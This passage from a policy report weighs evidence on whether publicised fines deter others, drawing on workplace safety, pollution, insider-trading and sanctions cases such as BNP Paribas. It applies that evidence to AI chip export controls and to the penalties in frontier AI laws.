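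Johnson's results give some support to exemplary penalties, but OSHA did not rely on a few huge fines. About 1% of its roughly 150,000 inspections in the period he studied produced a fine above the cutoff. That is several hundred cases a year, far more than the 53 administrative actions BIS completed in fiscal year 2025. Most of the fines near the cutoff would be trivial for a server maker. Johnson's evidence therefore supports publicising many modest cases close to the firms that need to hear about them, but it provides little evidence about the effect of a single $252 million fine.

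### Why employers responded

An employer who read one of these press releases had little reason to think OSHA would visit them next. If inspectors visit 1% of workplaces a year and 1% of inspections end in a fine above the cutoff, the average workplace has roughly a one-in-10,000 chance each year of a fine large enough for a press release. The chance is higher in construction and manufacturing, where OSHA does most of its inspections. Even so, a risk-neutral employer would not cut violations by 73% to avoid such a small risk. Either employers greatly overestimated the risk, as availability bias would predict, or someone other than OSHA was putting pressure on them.

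Johnson thinks the pressure came largely from workers. Workers who read that a nearby plant is dangerous may look around their own and demand repairs or higher pay, or leave. They can judge their own workplace without an inspector. If this explanation is right, press releases should have the most effect where workers have bargaining power. In counties where unions were relatively common, a release led to about 3.9 fewer violations per inspection, and in counties where they were rare it led to no improvement. The 3.9 is larger than the average number of violations in the whole comparison group, so either the unionised counties started out much worse or the estimate is too high. But *Regulation by shaming* (2020), the American Economic Association's summary of the published paper, repeats the contrast between areas with strong and weak unions and adds that local news coverage made the releases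 more effective.

Two other results fit this explanation. Neighbours improved their compliance with safety rules in general, not especially with the rules the publicised employer had broken, which suggests they were not just learning what OSHA was looking for. Publicised employers also seemed to improve more than employers who paid almost the same fine without a press release, although both groups had similar experience of being fined. Customers can add to the pressure. Starbucks dropped a flavouring manufacturer a week after a press release described the manufacturer's violations, according to Duke's Sanford School of Public Policy, where Johnson worked.

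Publicity can also prompt workers to report their employers. *The Effects of Regulators' Press Releases on Employee Whistleblowing* (Heese and Leonelli, 2025) studied 554 OSHA press releases issued between 2003 and 2023 and found that tips about other firms in the same industry and county rose by about 15% after a release, or roughly 400 extra tips in total. OSHA carried out more inspections as a result and found more violations. Tips rose only after releases that the news media covered, and mainly after those that mentioned OSHA's whistleblower programme. The effect was strongest in counties far from an OSHA office, where inspectors were scarce, and disappeared after about six months.

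Workers have much less reason to object to chip diversion than to a missing guardrail on a factory floor, because sending a server to Shanghai harms nobody in the warehouse that packed it. Their employer may even pay them well to relabel it. Customers also have little reason to object, since cloud companies buying servers care about price, quality and delivery. Super Micro has reported no loss of business since its co-founder was indicted.

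A chip seller's suppliers, lenders and shareholders are the most likely to punish it. Nvidia stopped selling to Megaspeed soon after BIS asked for its records, and Super Micro's shareholders sued after the charges. A distributor that sees a rival lose its supply of Nvidia chips has a strong reason to check its own customers. This could spread a penalty's effect to other firms, but it depends heavily on Nvidia, which earns money from the sales it would have to refuse.

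Heese and Leonelli's finding about tips may transfer more easily, because OSHA's press releases prompted tips without offering a reward. In each announcement, BIS could explain how to report a suspicious shipment and state whether a tip had started the case. Employees could still fear losing their jobs. Heese and Leonelli found that tips rose mainly in states with strong unions, where workers have more protection from retaliation. Workers abroad who pack servers for a smuggler may also have little reason to trust an American agency.

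### Fines on paper mills

*Regulator Reputation, Enforcement, and Environmental Compliance* (Shimshack and Ward, 2005) provides evidence that firms respond to the regulator itself, rather than to workers or customers. It covers 217 large American pulp and paper mills between 1988 and 1996. Each mill had a permit that limited its discharges of two common water pollutants and reported those discharges every month. Regulators inspected each mill about once a year. State agencies enforced most of the permits, and regional offices of the federal Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) enforced the rest.

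Over those nine years the regulators recorded 423 violations and imposed 24 fines, which averaged $48,000. Shimshack and Ward found that one additional fine cut the statewide violation rate by about two-thirds in the following year. A response shared by every mill in the state accounted for a 64% fall, and the fined mill's own extra response raised the total only to 67%. In the second year the shared effect shrank to about 27% and was no longer statistically significant.

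Shimshack and Ward attribute the result to the regulator's reputation. A mill does not know how strict its regulator is, so it watches what happens to other mills. When one mill is fined, the others expect the same treatment, and when a violation goes unpunished, they expect leniency. Mills give more weight to recent events because the regulator's policy may have changed, so the effect of a fine wears off. If a fine worked mainly by hurting the mill that paid it, that mill would have improved much more than the others.

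This evidence is weaker than Johnson's because Shimshack and Ward had no cutoff that separated otherwise similar cases. They allowed for lasting differences between states and for changes over time, but regulators tend to impose a fine after a run of violations, and violations might then have fallen even without the fine. They also assumed that mills respond only to their own state's regulator, and did not test whether news of a fine crossed state borders.

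The study is also weak evidence on the value of very large fines. Shimshack and Ward estimated that a fine 1% larger was followed by about 0.11% fewer violations, so doubling a fine would reduce violations by roughly 7%. But the data included only 24 fines, so their measure of size mostly separated states that had imposed a fine from states that had not. The study does show that ordinary fines of tens of thousands of dollars can have a large effect when other firms notice them. Formal warnings and orders that carried no financial penalty had no detectable effect on any mill. That result is evidence against the early steps of responsive regulation, unless firms can see that ignoring a warning leads to a fine.

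Regulators knew about nearly all of the mills' violations, unlike those of chip sellers, because the mills reported their discharges every month. Shimshack and Ward found no sign that mills reported more pollution when an inspector was present. But regulators imposed only one fine for every 18 violations, so a mill could expect them to notice a violation and do nothing. A fine on another mill raised the expected chance of being fined for a known violation, which had plenty of room to rise.

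The table compares the mills with chip sellers, using Epoch's assumed detection rate of 25% and an illustrative 40% chance of punishment after that.

| | Paper mills | Chip sellers |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of discovery | Nearly 100% | 25% |
| Chance of punishment once discovered | 6% | 40% |
| Overall chance of punishment | 6% | 10% |
| Overall chance if every discovered violation led to punishment | Nearly 100% | 25% |

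A reputation for strictness could make punishment of a mill almost certain, but it could not raise a chip seller's chance of punishment above 25% if the seller judged the odds of discovery correctly. Reaching 25% would still be valuable, because the maximum fine deters a seller with a 30% profit margin at that chance but not at 10%. The limit would be lower for a small scheme, which officials are less likely to discover.

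BIS would also have trouble using a few big cases to earn a reputation for punishing every violation it discovers. The Applied Materials fine shows sellers that BIS is willing to punish a large company. To believe that it will punish every violation it discovers, they would have to see it finish most of its cases, which is difficult with its present backlog.

### What managers remember about other firms' penalties

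Shimshack and Ward used mills' behaviour to infer what the mills had learned, whereas Thornton, Gunningham and Kagan (2005), in *General Deterrence and Corporate Environmental Behavior*, asked managers directly. They chose eight "signal cases", serious penalties that the EPA had announced in the second half of 2000. In one, a Louisiana chemical company that had repeatedly failed to repair leaks of ozone-depleting gases paid $4.5 million. The researchers telephoned people responsible for environmental compliance at 233 other firms in the same industries and areas.

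Only 42% of firms recognised the signal case from their own industry, even after hearing a description of it, but 89% could recall at least one fine on another company. About 63% said that hearing about another firm's penalty had at some point led them to act. Usually they had reviewed their existing compliance programme (57% of all firms), but 32% had installed new equipment. Thornton and colleagues estimated that 10% to 20% of firms had acted in response to the signal case itself.

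Managers who acted had not generally concluded that punishment was more likely. Managers who knew about more penalties mostly did not think regulators were more likely to catch a violator, and managers who thought detection and a fine were probable were no more likely to have acted. Most of the managers willing to guess the fine in the signal case guessed about a tenth of the real figure. These answers do not fit Becker's model, in which a penalty on one firm deters others by raising the cost they expect to pay.

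Thornton and colleagues suggest that penalties also remind firms that already mean to comply to check whether their staff are doing so, and reassure them that rivals who cheat will not get away with it. Chester Bowles, who ran American price controls during the Second World War, thought that 20% of people would obey any rule, 5% would try to evade it, and the other 75% would obey as long as the 5% were caught and punished. When told the real penalty in the signal case, 85% of the managers thought it reasonable.

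The survey is limited because managers reported their own conduct, and because careful firms may both remember more cases and do more to comply, without the cases causing the compliance. The interviews also took place decades after serious enforcement of environmental law began in the United States. Thornton and colleagues accept that publicised penalties may matter more when rules are new, as the chip controls still are.

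Some of this evidence supports large penalties. Of 40 sampled EPA announcements, only 10 received wide news coverage, and these generally involved a fine above $4 million or a prison sentence longer than 41 months. Managers who could describe a particular case also tended to remember large ones. Of those who gave a figure, 43% named a fine of at least $1 million. They might never have heard of a small fine on a company in another state. BIS's largest recent fines are well above these dollar amounts.

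A publicised penalty could plausibly remind legitimate chip companies to check their own compliance and reassure them that violators are punished. A manufacturer with a plant in Korea could read about the Applied Materials penalty and ask its lawyers to review its own exports. A server maker that turns away a doubtful Malaysian order loses the revenue, and might be less willing to refuse the next one if a rival fills the order and keeps the money. To reassure that company, the government would have to penalise the rival, which it has not yet done in the Super Micro case.

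Neither effect would change a smuggler's conduct much, because a smuggler has no compliance programme to review and is not reassured when cheats are punished. Thornton and colleagues excluded "wholly illegal enterprises", such as unlicensed businesses and people who dump waste at night, from their signal cases. They speculate that ordinary fear of punishment may deter firms that know they are breaking the law, but their survey could not test this.

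Steady enforcement may matter more than any one case. For a companion study, *Motivating Management*, Gunningham, Thornton and Kagan (2004) interviewed managers of electroplating and chemical firms. They found that the overall effect of sustained inspection and enforcement mattered far more to these managers than their own past penalties or news of other firms' penalties. They also found that deterrence of every kind worried small and medium-sized firms much more than large ones. This is some reason to doubt that only large companies respond to penalties, though the small firms studied were established businesses, not front companies.

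### When a penalty makes others bolder

A publicised case can also have the opposite effect. Ahn, Jennings and Jia studied insider trading, in which company insiders trade shares using information the public does not have. After the SEC announced an insider-trading case in an industry, insiders at other firms in the same industry traded 13% more by value, relative to the average, just before their own companies announced earnings. They also tended to sell before bad news.

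Ahn and colleagues think these insiders were judging how busy the SEC was. Between 2001 and 2019, the SEC brought only one such case a year in 90% of the industries where it brought any. An insider who saw a case against a competitor could conclude that the agency had finished with that industry for now. *Deterrence or Displacement*, their paper on these results, also reports that the effect was stronger when the SEC was short of resources. Earlier research found that cases do deter the defendant's colleagues. Trading before an earnings announcement is not always illegal, so the 13% does not measure crime directly, but the timing and direction of the trades make an innocent explanation less likely.

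Chip sellers could reason the same way. A distributor that reads about the Super Micro and Megaspeed prosecutions might expect BIS to have few agents left for anyone else. The SEC result suggests BIS should bring several cases in the same trade close together, so that the first penalty looks like the start of a campaign. Server makers and their customers may see the 2026 charges connected with Super Micro and Megaspeed as such a campaign. The large civil fines look less like one because none fell on a seller of AI chips.

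The effect of a penalty on other firms also fades. Ghoshal, Bengtzen and Roberts (2020) found in *Short Memories* that when the SEC imposed harsher sanctions than before, insiders leaked information differently for about 24 months. Cases that followed a long quiet period had more effect than others, but Ghoshal and colleagues concluded that regulators must act regularly to maintain deterrence. Together with the evidence from paper mills, where most of the effect had gone by the second year, this suggests that BIS would need a new case in each part of the chip trade at least every year or two.

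### Which chip companies would notice

Johnson found that spillover did not extend beyond the penalised firm's industry, which is a problem for BIS. He used broad categories, with all manufacturing in one, so Applied Materials and a server maker would count as peers, but a wholesale distributor or a data-centre operator would not. If managers in the chip trade group firms in a similar way, the biggest recent fine may have influenced server makers but had little effect on the distributors in Singapore and Malaysia through whom smugglers are accused of moving chips. Even a server maker could dismiss the case as a dispute about assembling machinery in Korea.

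Distance may matter less for chips than it did for workplace safety. OSHA relied on local newspapers, whereas export lawyers and the trade press reach large companies all over the world. A small reseller in Kuala Lumpur may not hear from either, and is more likely to learn of a penalty from its supplier, which could describe the case when asking for better customer records. The November 2026 rule gives American suppliers a stronger reason to ask.

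These differences suggest that a well-publicised chip penalty would most affect companies that already employ compliance staff, recognise themselves in the case and can afford to refuse an order. Some of these companies are important, and a big fine that led more of them to refuse orders like the one for 750 servers in 2023 would keep chips out of China. But the estimates from safety and pollution cannot reliably predict how many more would refuse, because OSHA could reduce violations by giving workers a reason to press their employers, and paper mills reported their own pollution every month.

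BIS could measure this effect. Johnson could compare employers because OSHA planned many of its inspections in advance, independently of complaints or accidents, so the results were not distorted by which firms had attracted suspicion. If BIS chose some companies for end-use checks at random, it could compare what inspectors found before and after each large penalty, both in the violator's trade and in others. The sample would probably be too small to detect a modest change, and a buyer who expected the visit could stage it, as the defendants in the Super Micro case allegedly did. But the comparison would give BIS a first estimate of its fines' effect on other companies.

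## Whether large sanctions fines reduced forbidden trade

Researchers have used government statistics on trade with sanctioned countries to see how companies responded to OFAC's fines. OFAC is also the closest precedent for what BIS is attempting, because it is a small agency that heavily punishes a few companies for forbidden business abroad. Most of its largest fines fell on European banks. The biggest case was against BNP Paribas, a French bank that an American prosecutor called the world's fourth largest.

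### What BNP Paribas did

In June 2014 BNP Paribas agreed to plead guilty to moving more than $8.8 billion through the American financial system for US-sanctioned customers in Sudan, Iran and Cuba. It agreed to pay $8.97 billion, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *BNP Paribas Agrees to Plead Guilty and to Pay $8.9 Billion*.

American law could reach these customers because dollar payments between foreign banks usually pass through a bank in the United States. Those banks use software to search each payment message for sanctioned names. The U.S. Department of Justice's *United States v. BNP Paribas S.A.* (2014), which contains the facts BNP admitted, describes how the bank's staff got past the software by leaving the names out of the messages. Some of the payment instructions had a stamp warning of the American embargo.

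The Geneva branch also used what its staff called satellite banks, which were neither Sudanese nor American and had no corporate connection to BNP. A Sudanese bank would move money to a satellite's account inside BNP Geneva, and the satellite would then send the same amount through an American bank, which saw only the satellite's name. BNP and the satellites often waited a day or two between the transfers so that nobody could match them. Front companies in Malaysia allegedly play the same role for chip smugglers.

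Sudan depended heavily on BNP Geneva. By 2006 the branch managed letters of credit (a bank's promises to pay a seller) for about a quarter of Sudan's exports and a fifth of its imports. Deposits there made up about half of the country's foreign currency assets.

BNP's compliance officers objected several times. In September 2005 the Swiss officers raised their concerns at a meeting of senior executives, where an executive from Paris dismissed the concerns and asked that nobody take minutes. In July 2006 the bank told all its branches that American sanctions applied to dollar payments, but over the next year it still moved about $6.4 billion for Sudanese customers.

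### What made BNP stop

The case is useful for studying deterrence because its timeline shows what BNP did after each step the authorities took against it or other banks.

| Date | What the authorities did | What BNP did |
|---|---|---|
| 2004 | Regulators criticised controls at BNP's New York branch | Sent the payments through an unrelated American bank |
| December 2005 | The Dutch bank ABN AMRO agreed to pay $80 million | Continued |
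| May 2007 | OFAC asked BNP about its Sudanese payments | Ended dollar business with Sudan in June |
| From 2009 | Manhattan prosecutors settled a series of cases with large banks | Continued with Cuba until early 2010 and handled $100.5 million linked to an Iranian oil company |
| Early 2010 | Prosecutors approached BNP | Continued with a Dubai company controlled from Iran until November 2012 |

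The penalty on ABN AMRO should have been an obvious warning to BNP. The *Joint News Release* from FinCEN, the Treasury agency that polices money laundering, records that regulators ordered the Dutch bank to improve its compliance systems worldwide. Alacra, a company that sells compliance information, says the case covered both sanctions and money-laundering failures. BNP still kept serving Sudan for another 18 months and stopped only when OFAC asked about BNP's own payments.

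This sequence supports Nagin's view that people respond more to the chance of being caught than to the size of the punishment. But BNP is in the court records because deterrence failed, and a bank that dropped its Sudanese customers after reading about ABN AMRO would not appear there. Direct attention did not always work either. The criticism of 2004 only moved the payments to another bank, and BNP handled $586 million for the Dubai company after December 2011, while it was supposedly cooperating with prosecutors.

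The authorities seem to have learned of the conduct in more than one way. OFAC already had suspicions in 2007, and the New York City Mayor's Office's *Statement by Mayor de Blasio and DA Vance* (2015) credits the Manhattan District Attorney with starting the criminal case. The law firm Getnick & Getnick's *BNP Paribas to Plead Guilty and Pay $8.9 Billion* attributes the case to a whistle-blower's tip but gives no details.

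### Why the penalty was so large

Prosecutors set BNP's criminal fine at $140 million, twice what the bank had gained, so they put the gain at about $70 million. BNP also forfeited the $8.83 billion it had moved. The total penalty was about 128 times the gain but only slightly more than the value of the payments, because a bank earns very little on each dollar it transfers. In the earlier break-even formula, p > m / k, BNP's profit m was about 0.8% of the transaction value and its penalty k was about 1.02 times that value. A risk-neutral bank that expected this penalty would stop if it thought its chance of paying was above about 0.8%.

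BNP did not expect such a large penalty. The Manhattan District Attorney said in 2014 that his office had settled seven large sanctions cases since 2009, totaling about $12 billion. The six besides BNP's averaged roughly $530 million. BNP's lawyers had also advised in 2004 that it might escape punishment by using an unrelated American bank, although they and another firm corrected this advice in 2006. The $70 million leaves out the value of the relationships BNP was trying to keep in Sudan, just as Applied Materials was trying to keep its relationship with SMIC.

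OFAC's share of the penalty was $963 million, about a ninth of the total, and payments to the Justice Department covered it. Federal and Manhattan prosecutors, the Federal Reserve and New York's financial regulator applied the rest of the pressure. BIS works with the Justice Department, but it has no partner like a state regulator that supervises the violator every day.

New York's regulator also required BNP to part with 13 employees, including its chief operating officer, and to suspend dollar clearing for a year in the business lines most involved. Newsweek reported that the talks with this regulator appeared to be the most difficult, and that the regulator tried to stop the bank from moving the affected clients to other branches. The suspension resembled a denial order, but it covered only part of the business and gave the bank six months to prepare. BIS could impose similar limited bans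 on companies that are too important to cut off completely, and these bans would be easier to sustain than the order against ZTE.

The penalty hurt BNP Paribas without threatening its survival. The bank announced an exceptional charge of €5.8 billion for the second quarter of 2014, on top of money it had already set aside.

### How other banks responded

Some banks had become more careful before BNP pleaded guilty. In December 2011 a British bank blocked a payment involving BNP's Dubai customer and refused to deal with that company again because of its links to Iran. The next month the American branch of a German bank rejected another payment after researching who controlled the company. Prosecutors had been settling large bank cases for more than two years by then, so the fines may have prompted these checks, but the BNP file contains no proof that they did.

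The District Attorney went further and said that the seven cases had produced "a fundamental change in the way all banks conduct their business". He had an obvious interest in that conclusion, but later enforcement figures give it some support. Early and Preble report that the share of OFAC's actions involving banks and other financial firms fell from 37% under President Obama to 26% during President Trump's first term. They suggest that OFAC may have had fewer large violators left to find, though it was also losing experienced staff.

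Timofeev's *U.S. Enforcement of Economic Sanctions* (2025) examined what happened to the punished firms. Ivan Timofeev directs the Russian International Affairs Council in Moscow, but his figures on fines come from OFAC's published cases. Of 293 fines between 2009 and 2025, 241 were for a first violation, and OFAC explicitly described only three as repeat offences. If every firm had offended again and OFAC had caught one in ten, there would have been about 29 repeat cases. The true number of repeat cases is uncertain because OFAC did not classify the other 49 fines, and because fines come on average more than six years after the violation, so some repeat offenders may not have been fined yet. Still, most punished firms seem to have stopped violating sanctions.

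### Lawful business that banks abandoned

Banks also dropped customers they could legally serve, a practice called de-risking or over-compliance. A bank does this when the profit from a customer is too small to justify any risk of a fine, or even the cost of checking the customer.

Suppose an aid agency wants to send $1 million to a clinic in Syria and the bank would earn $1,000 on the transfer. If the payment reaches a forbidden party, the maximum fine is $2 million. A risk-neutral bank would refuse the transfer if it thought the chance of that fine was above one in 2,000. The cut-off for a chip seller with a 10% margin was one in 20, so the bank would refuse at a hundredth of the risk. The bank might refuse even if it were almost sure that the payment was lawful, because an hour or two of a lawyer's time to check it could cost more than the bank would earn.

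Exemptions for food, medicine and relief work often fail in practice because they make a payment legal without covering the cost of the bank's checks. Portela notes that OFAC has penalised medical and pharmaceutical companies, sometimes perhaps with good reason, and suggests that this may help explain why humanitarian exemptions did not work as planned. Banks that know of such cases have another reason to avoid even legal payments.

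The law review article *Keeping Sanctions "Smart"* (2023) discusses several remedies, including "road shows", in which officials travel abroad to explain which business remains lawful, and comfort letters, in which the government assures a bank that it will not punish a particular transaction. These measures can lower the risk of a fine, but the bank still earns little from the business.

Iran is the best example of how far the fear of American penalties can reach. After the United States left the Iran nuclear deal in 2018 and reimposed its sanctions, European governments still supported the deal and created a special payment channel to keep trade going. Portela reports that they could do little to stop their own companies from leaving Iran. OFAC was issuing few large fines at the time, so companies either still feared fines because of earlier cases or mainly feared losing access to the United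 States.

De-risking partly helps officials who want to put as much economic pressure as possible on Iran. But some of the harm falls on people who need medicine, and de-risking also weakens Washington's position in negotiations. A government that makes concessions in return for sanctions relief will gain little if banks still refuse to handle its trade.

### What happened to trade after the fines

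In *Does Punishing Sanctions Busters Work* (2022), Early and Timothy Peterson, a political scientist at Arizona State University, studied American trade with sanctioned countries between 2003 and 2015. They knew of no earlier study that had measured how specific enforcement policies changed companies' behaviour. They expected this trade to be lower after OFAC's enforcement actions, because American companies would respond to the risk of a penalty and the disruption it causes. They also expected more frequent and more severe penalties to have a stronger effect, and penalties on foreign violators to matter as well as those on American ones. They found that OFAC's actions reduced trade in several of these ways.

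Early and Peterson (2024), in *The Enforcement of U.S. Economic Sanctions and Global De-risking Behavior*, then looked at trade between sanctioned countries and countries other than the United States over the same years. Trade again fell significantly after American penalties, even when the punished company came from neither of the two trading countries. A fine on a French bank, for example, might be followed by lower trade between Germany and Iran. Advocates of exemplary penalties hope for this kind of spillover.

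Both studies measure recorded trade, however, and much recorded trade with sanctioned countries is lawful. American sanctions on Iran and Sudan contained exemptions, and many sanctions cover only certain people or goods. Goods smuggled through Dubai with false papers are recorded as trade with Dubai. A fall in recorded trade could therefore mean that companies stopped breaking the law, abandoned lawful business, or hid forbidden business better. Early and Peterson interpret the 2024 result as evidence of de-risking, which would mean that some of the lost trade was legal.

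Chip controls are meant to stop a particular product from reaching particular buyers. If a large fine led American companies to sell fewer servers to Malaysia, exports would fall even if every smuggler kept working.

### Whether the fines caused the fall

When a government becomes more worried about a country, it often tightens sanctions and pursues violators more vigorously at the same time. Until November 2008, for instance, American banks could handle dollar payments connected to Iran if the money moved between two banks that were neither American nor Iranian. OFAC ended this exemption shortly before the series of large bank settlements began, so legal dollar trade with Iran would have shrunk after 2008 even without fines. World trade also collapsed that winter because of the financial crisis.

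Sanctions may also change how companies in other countries behave without any enforcement. *Sanctions and Third-party Compliance with US Foreign Policy Preferences*, a study of trade in goods with both civilian and military uses, argues that sanctions show what Washington wants and how much leverage it has, so third parties may change their conduct before anyone threatens them. AI chips also have both civilian and military uses. If that argument is right, some of the decline that Early and Peterson associate with penalties may come from the sanctions themselves.

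The result for third countries has another possible explanation. BNP Geneva financed Sudan's trade with many countries. When it withdrew, a German exporter that did not fear OFAC could have lost its Sudanese customer because the customer could no longer get a letter of credit. Trade would then have fallen between two countries that had nothing to do with the case, even though only BNP had decided to stop doing business with Sudan.

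If OFAC fined companies as soon as trade with a country surged, trade might fall afterwards on its own. The long delay before most fines makes this explanation less likely, because a fine that arrives six years after the violation is unlikely to be a response to a recent surge. The delay could also hide part of the effect of enforcement. BNP ended its Sudanese business in 2007 because of an inquiry, and a researcher who looked only at trade after the 2014 penalty would miss that change.

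It is even harder to tell whether any reduction in trade came from the number of fines or their size. ACSS (2016), an association of sanctions specialists, counted more than 900 published OFAC actions from 2003 to 2015, over 90% of which ended in a settlement with a financial penalty. As the earlier comparison showed, the number of actions fell sharply around 2009 and the average fine rose sharply. Any difference in trade between the two periods could reflect larger fines, tighter Iran sanctions or the financial crisis. A clearer test would need a country for which OFAC raised its fines while the rules and the number of cases stayed the same. The studies also end in 2015, so they include only about 18 months of trade after the BNP settlement.

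Together, the two studies make it more likely than not that OFAC's penalties reduced trade with sanctioned countries. Johnson's workplace safety estimates are stronger evidence of causation, because sanctions have no cutoff like the one he used.

### Whom OFAC fines most

Preble and Early's study shows which violators OFAC fines most heavily, but they did not test whether the fines deter others. It covers penalties that OFAC published between 2010 and 2021 on 154 domestic and 53 foreign firms. They scored each firm's prominence by whether it was publicly traded, was on the Fortune Global 500 list of the largest companies, and had a well-known brand. They then tested whether prominent firms paid more after allowing for factors such as how serious OFAC considered the violation.

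Famous companies did pay more, by the multiples given earlier, although the estimate for the most prominent foreign firms was too imprecise to be statistically significant. The study also includes only cases that OFAC made public. If OFAC settles famous companies' small violations quietly and publishes only their serious ones, famous companies will seem to receive heavier fines for that reason alone.

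The study supports the claim that OFAC picks its examples for publicity, but evidence that those examples deter violations has to come from other sources, mainly the trade studies.

Portela had called for such evidence in 2021. She praised Early and Preble's earlier account of whale hunting but thought very little was known about how governments enforce sanctions. She saw research on the incentives that enforcement creates for companies as the most urgent need. Early and Peterson have since partly answered that question for whole countries. Nobody has yet followed individual companies to see which changed their checks, dropped customers or carried on after a big fine.

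### Enforcement since 2021

OFAC's fines have remained very uneven. They totalled about $42.7 million in 2022 and more than $1.5 billion in 2023, the most OFAC had ever imposed in a year, according to Morrison Foerster's *U.S. Sanctions Enforcement*. The 2023 total came from only 17 cases, and the cryptocurrency exchange Binance alone paid $969 million. In 2024, OFAC published fewer cases than in recent years, according to Morrison Foerster's next annual review.

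Over the longer period that Timofeev studied, ten cases produced $5.75 billion of the $7.3 billion in fines, and nine of them involved large banks from the European Union, Britain or Switzerland. The 71 foreign companies in his data paid about $98 million on average, while the 191 American ones paid about $1.4 million. According to Portela, foreign companies made up a growing share of OFAC's cases, reaching 43% in the first years of the Trump administration.

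The server makers and chip designers that a large penalty would be most likely to influence are mostly American companies, which employ Americans and lobby Congress. OFAC has rarely imposed a very large fine on such a company, so its record offers BIS little precedent. BIS's $252 million penalty on Applied Materials was much harsher than OFAC's usual treatment of American firms, but one case does not show that BIS could impose such penalties regularly.

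### How chips differ from dollars

An international bank needs access to dollars every working day, and it records every payment. Investigators could reconstruct thousands of BNP's transactions years later, even though the bank had removed the names, because the accounts of its customers and satellite banks were on its own books. There is no similar record of a server once a broker has it. The table compares a bank with two kinds of chip seller, using BNP's gain and the margins assumed earlier.

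| | Bank | Server maker | Chip broker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Profit as a share of value | 0.8% | 10% | 33% to 50% |
| Chance of punishment at which a fine of twice the value deters | 0.4% | 5% | 17% to 25% |
| Records | Every payment | Sales, but seldom the final user | Often forged |
| What it needs from the United States | Dollars, every day | Chips, every quarter | One willing supplier at a time |

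A fine would have to be about 13 times the value of the servers to deter a server maker as effectively as BNP's penalty would deter a bank that expected it. Even Self's bill would cap fines at less than a third of that. Much of OFAC's power over banks comes from their thin margins, which BIS cannot reproduce by changing its strategy.

Timofeev's evidence on goods shipped to Russia is a closer match for chips than the bank cases. Between February 2022 and January 2025, the United States placed secondary sanctions on 976 companies in other countries for helping Russia get around American sanctions. Secondary sanctions usually freeze a company's American assets and bar it from dealing with Americans, so they work much like a place on the Entity List, not like a fine. More than half of these companies had allegedly supplied goods on a priority list of items with military uses.

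None of the 976 targets was a large multinational, which Timofeev takes as a sign that the threat deters big companies. About 60% of the targets had no website, and he thinks they were probably created only to evade sanctions. One Indian company made more than 1,500 deliveries before the United States sanctioned it, and new companies replaced those it blacklisted. Timofeev concludes that the measures probably made the goods more expensive for Russia but did not stop them. He acknowledges that nobody knows what share of violations his data capture.

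A Moscow think tank has reason to emphasise that sanctions leak, but the American prosecutions of chip smugglers fit the same pattern, in which established companies deliver little directly to forbidden buyers while small traders with no established business to protect keep appearing. A higher price for smuggled chips would still be a partial success, since a Chinese developer that pays twice as much for each server can afford half as many.

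The chip trade may also be more concentrated than the trade in ordinary electronics. Two schemes made up 90% of the smuggling on Epoch's list, and only a few manufacturers can supply hundreds of millions of dollars' worth of servers. If a handful of large channels carry most of the chips, closing one could matter as much as BNP's withdrawal from Sudan. The sanctions record therefore supports penalties on server makers and large distributors more than it supports penalties on brokers.

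Chip smugglers also have to pay for what they buy, usually through a bank. A bank that already fears OFAC has the staff and software to question payments like those that two Malaysian shipping companies allegedly made to EarthMade. It could do so if BIS told it what to look for and the law held it liable for ignoring the signs. But the bank could not tell from a payment message whether the servers were going to Kuala Lumpur or Shanghai, and it might respond by closing the accounts of honest Malaysian buyers.

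## Whether penalties could make frontier AI obligations credible

The banks that OFAC fined were large, easy to find and unwilling to lose access to the American market. Frontier developers are more like those banks than like chip brokers. Training the most capable models takes so much money and computing power that only a few companies do it, and regulators know who they are. But the American laws that govern developers carry far smaller fines than sanctions law, and the breaches that matter most happen inside the companies, where outsiders cannot see them.

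### What the laws require and how much they can fine

California, New York and Illinois have passed closely related laws. Each applies to companies that train a model with more than 100 trillion trillion (10^26) calculations, which would take 30,000 Nvidia H100s about 39 days at full speed. Most duties fall on large frontier developers, those whose revenue, including affiliates' revenue, exceeded $500 million in the previous year.

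California's SB 53 (AGORA, *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025) has applied since January 2026. A large developer must write, publish and follow a frontier AI framework that explains how it decides whether a model could contribute to a catastrophe, how it reduces that risk and how it protects the model from theft. The law counts a risk as catastrophic if a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or destroy more than $1 billion of property. With each new model, the developer must publish a summary of its risk assessments. It must also send the state regular summaries of the risks from using its models internally, report "critical safety incidents" within 15 days, and avoid materially misleading statements about any of this.

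New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, follows the same plan. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the final version in March 2026. It gives rulemaking power to a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). The New York State Senate's text of the *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* requires developers to pay the office's costs and report incidents within 72 hours.

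Illinois goes further by requiring annual independent safety audits, starting in 2028. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* explains that SB 315, which also takes effect on 1 January 2027, is the first state law to require such audits. The law firm Cooley (2026) sees this as a shift from making companies document how they manage risk to making them show that their processes work.

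The European Union's AI Act places extra duties on companies that provide the most advanced general-purpose AI models. They must tell the European Commission when they are developing such a model, and must assess and reduce the risks it poses to society. These duties began on 2 August 2025, but the Commission could not impose fines until 2 August 2026. The maximum fine is 3% of worldwide turnover in the previous financial year or €15 million, whichever is higher, according to the European Commission's *Article 101*. The same maximum applies to a company that misleads the Commission, withholds documents or refuses access to a model. The Commission can fine companies only for intentional or negligent breaches.

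| Law | In force | Independent audit | Maximum fine | Who seeks or imposes it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | January 2026 | No | $1 million per violation | Attorney general, through a court |
| New York RAISE Act | 1 January 2027 | No | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | Attorney general, through a court |
| Illinois SB 315 | 1 January 2027 | Yes, from 2028 | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | Attorney general, through a court |
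| EU AI Act | Duties from August 2025, fines from August 2026 | No, but the Commission can evaluate models | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | European Commission, subject to the EU's Court of Justice |

Amendments cut the maximum fine in California's SB 53 from $10 million to $1 million, according to an analysis by the California Legislature. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* reports that New York made the same tenfold cut. New York's earlier maximums were $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for each later one. The main penalty clause in each state law covers only large developers. A smaller company that trains a model above the computing threshold must also report incidents, but the clause sets no fine for failing to do so.

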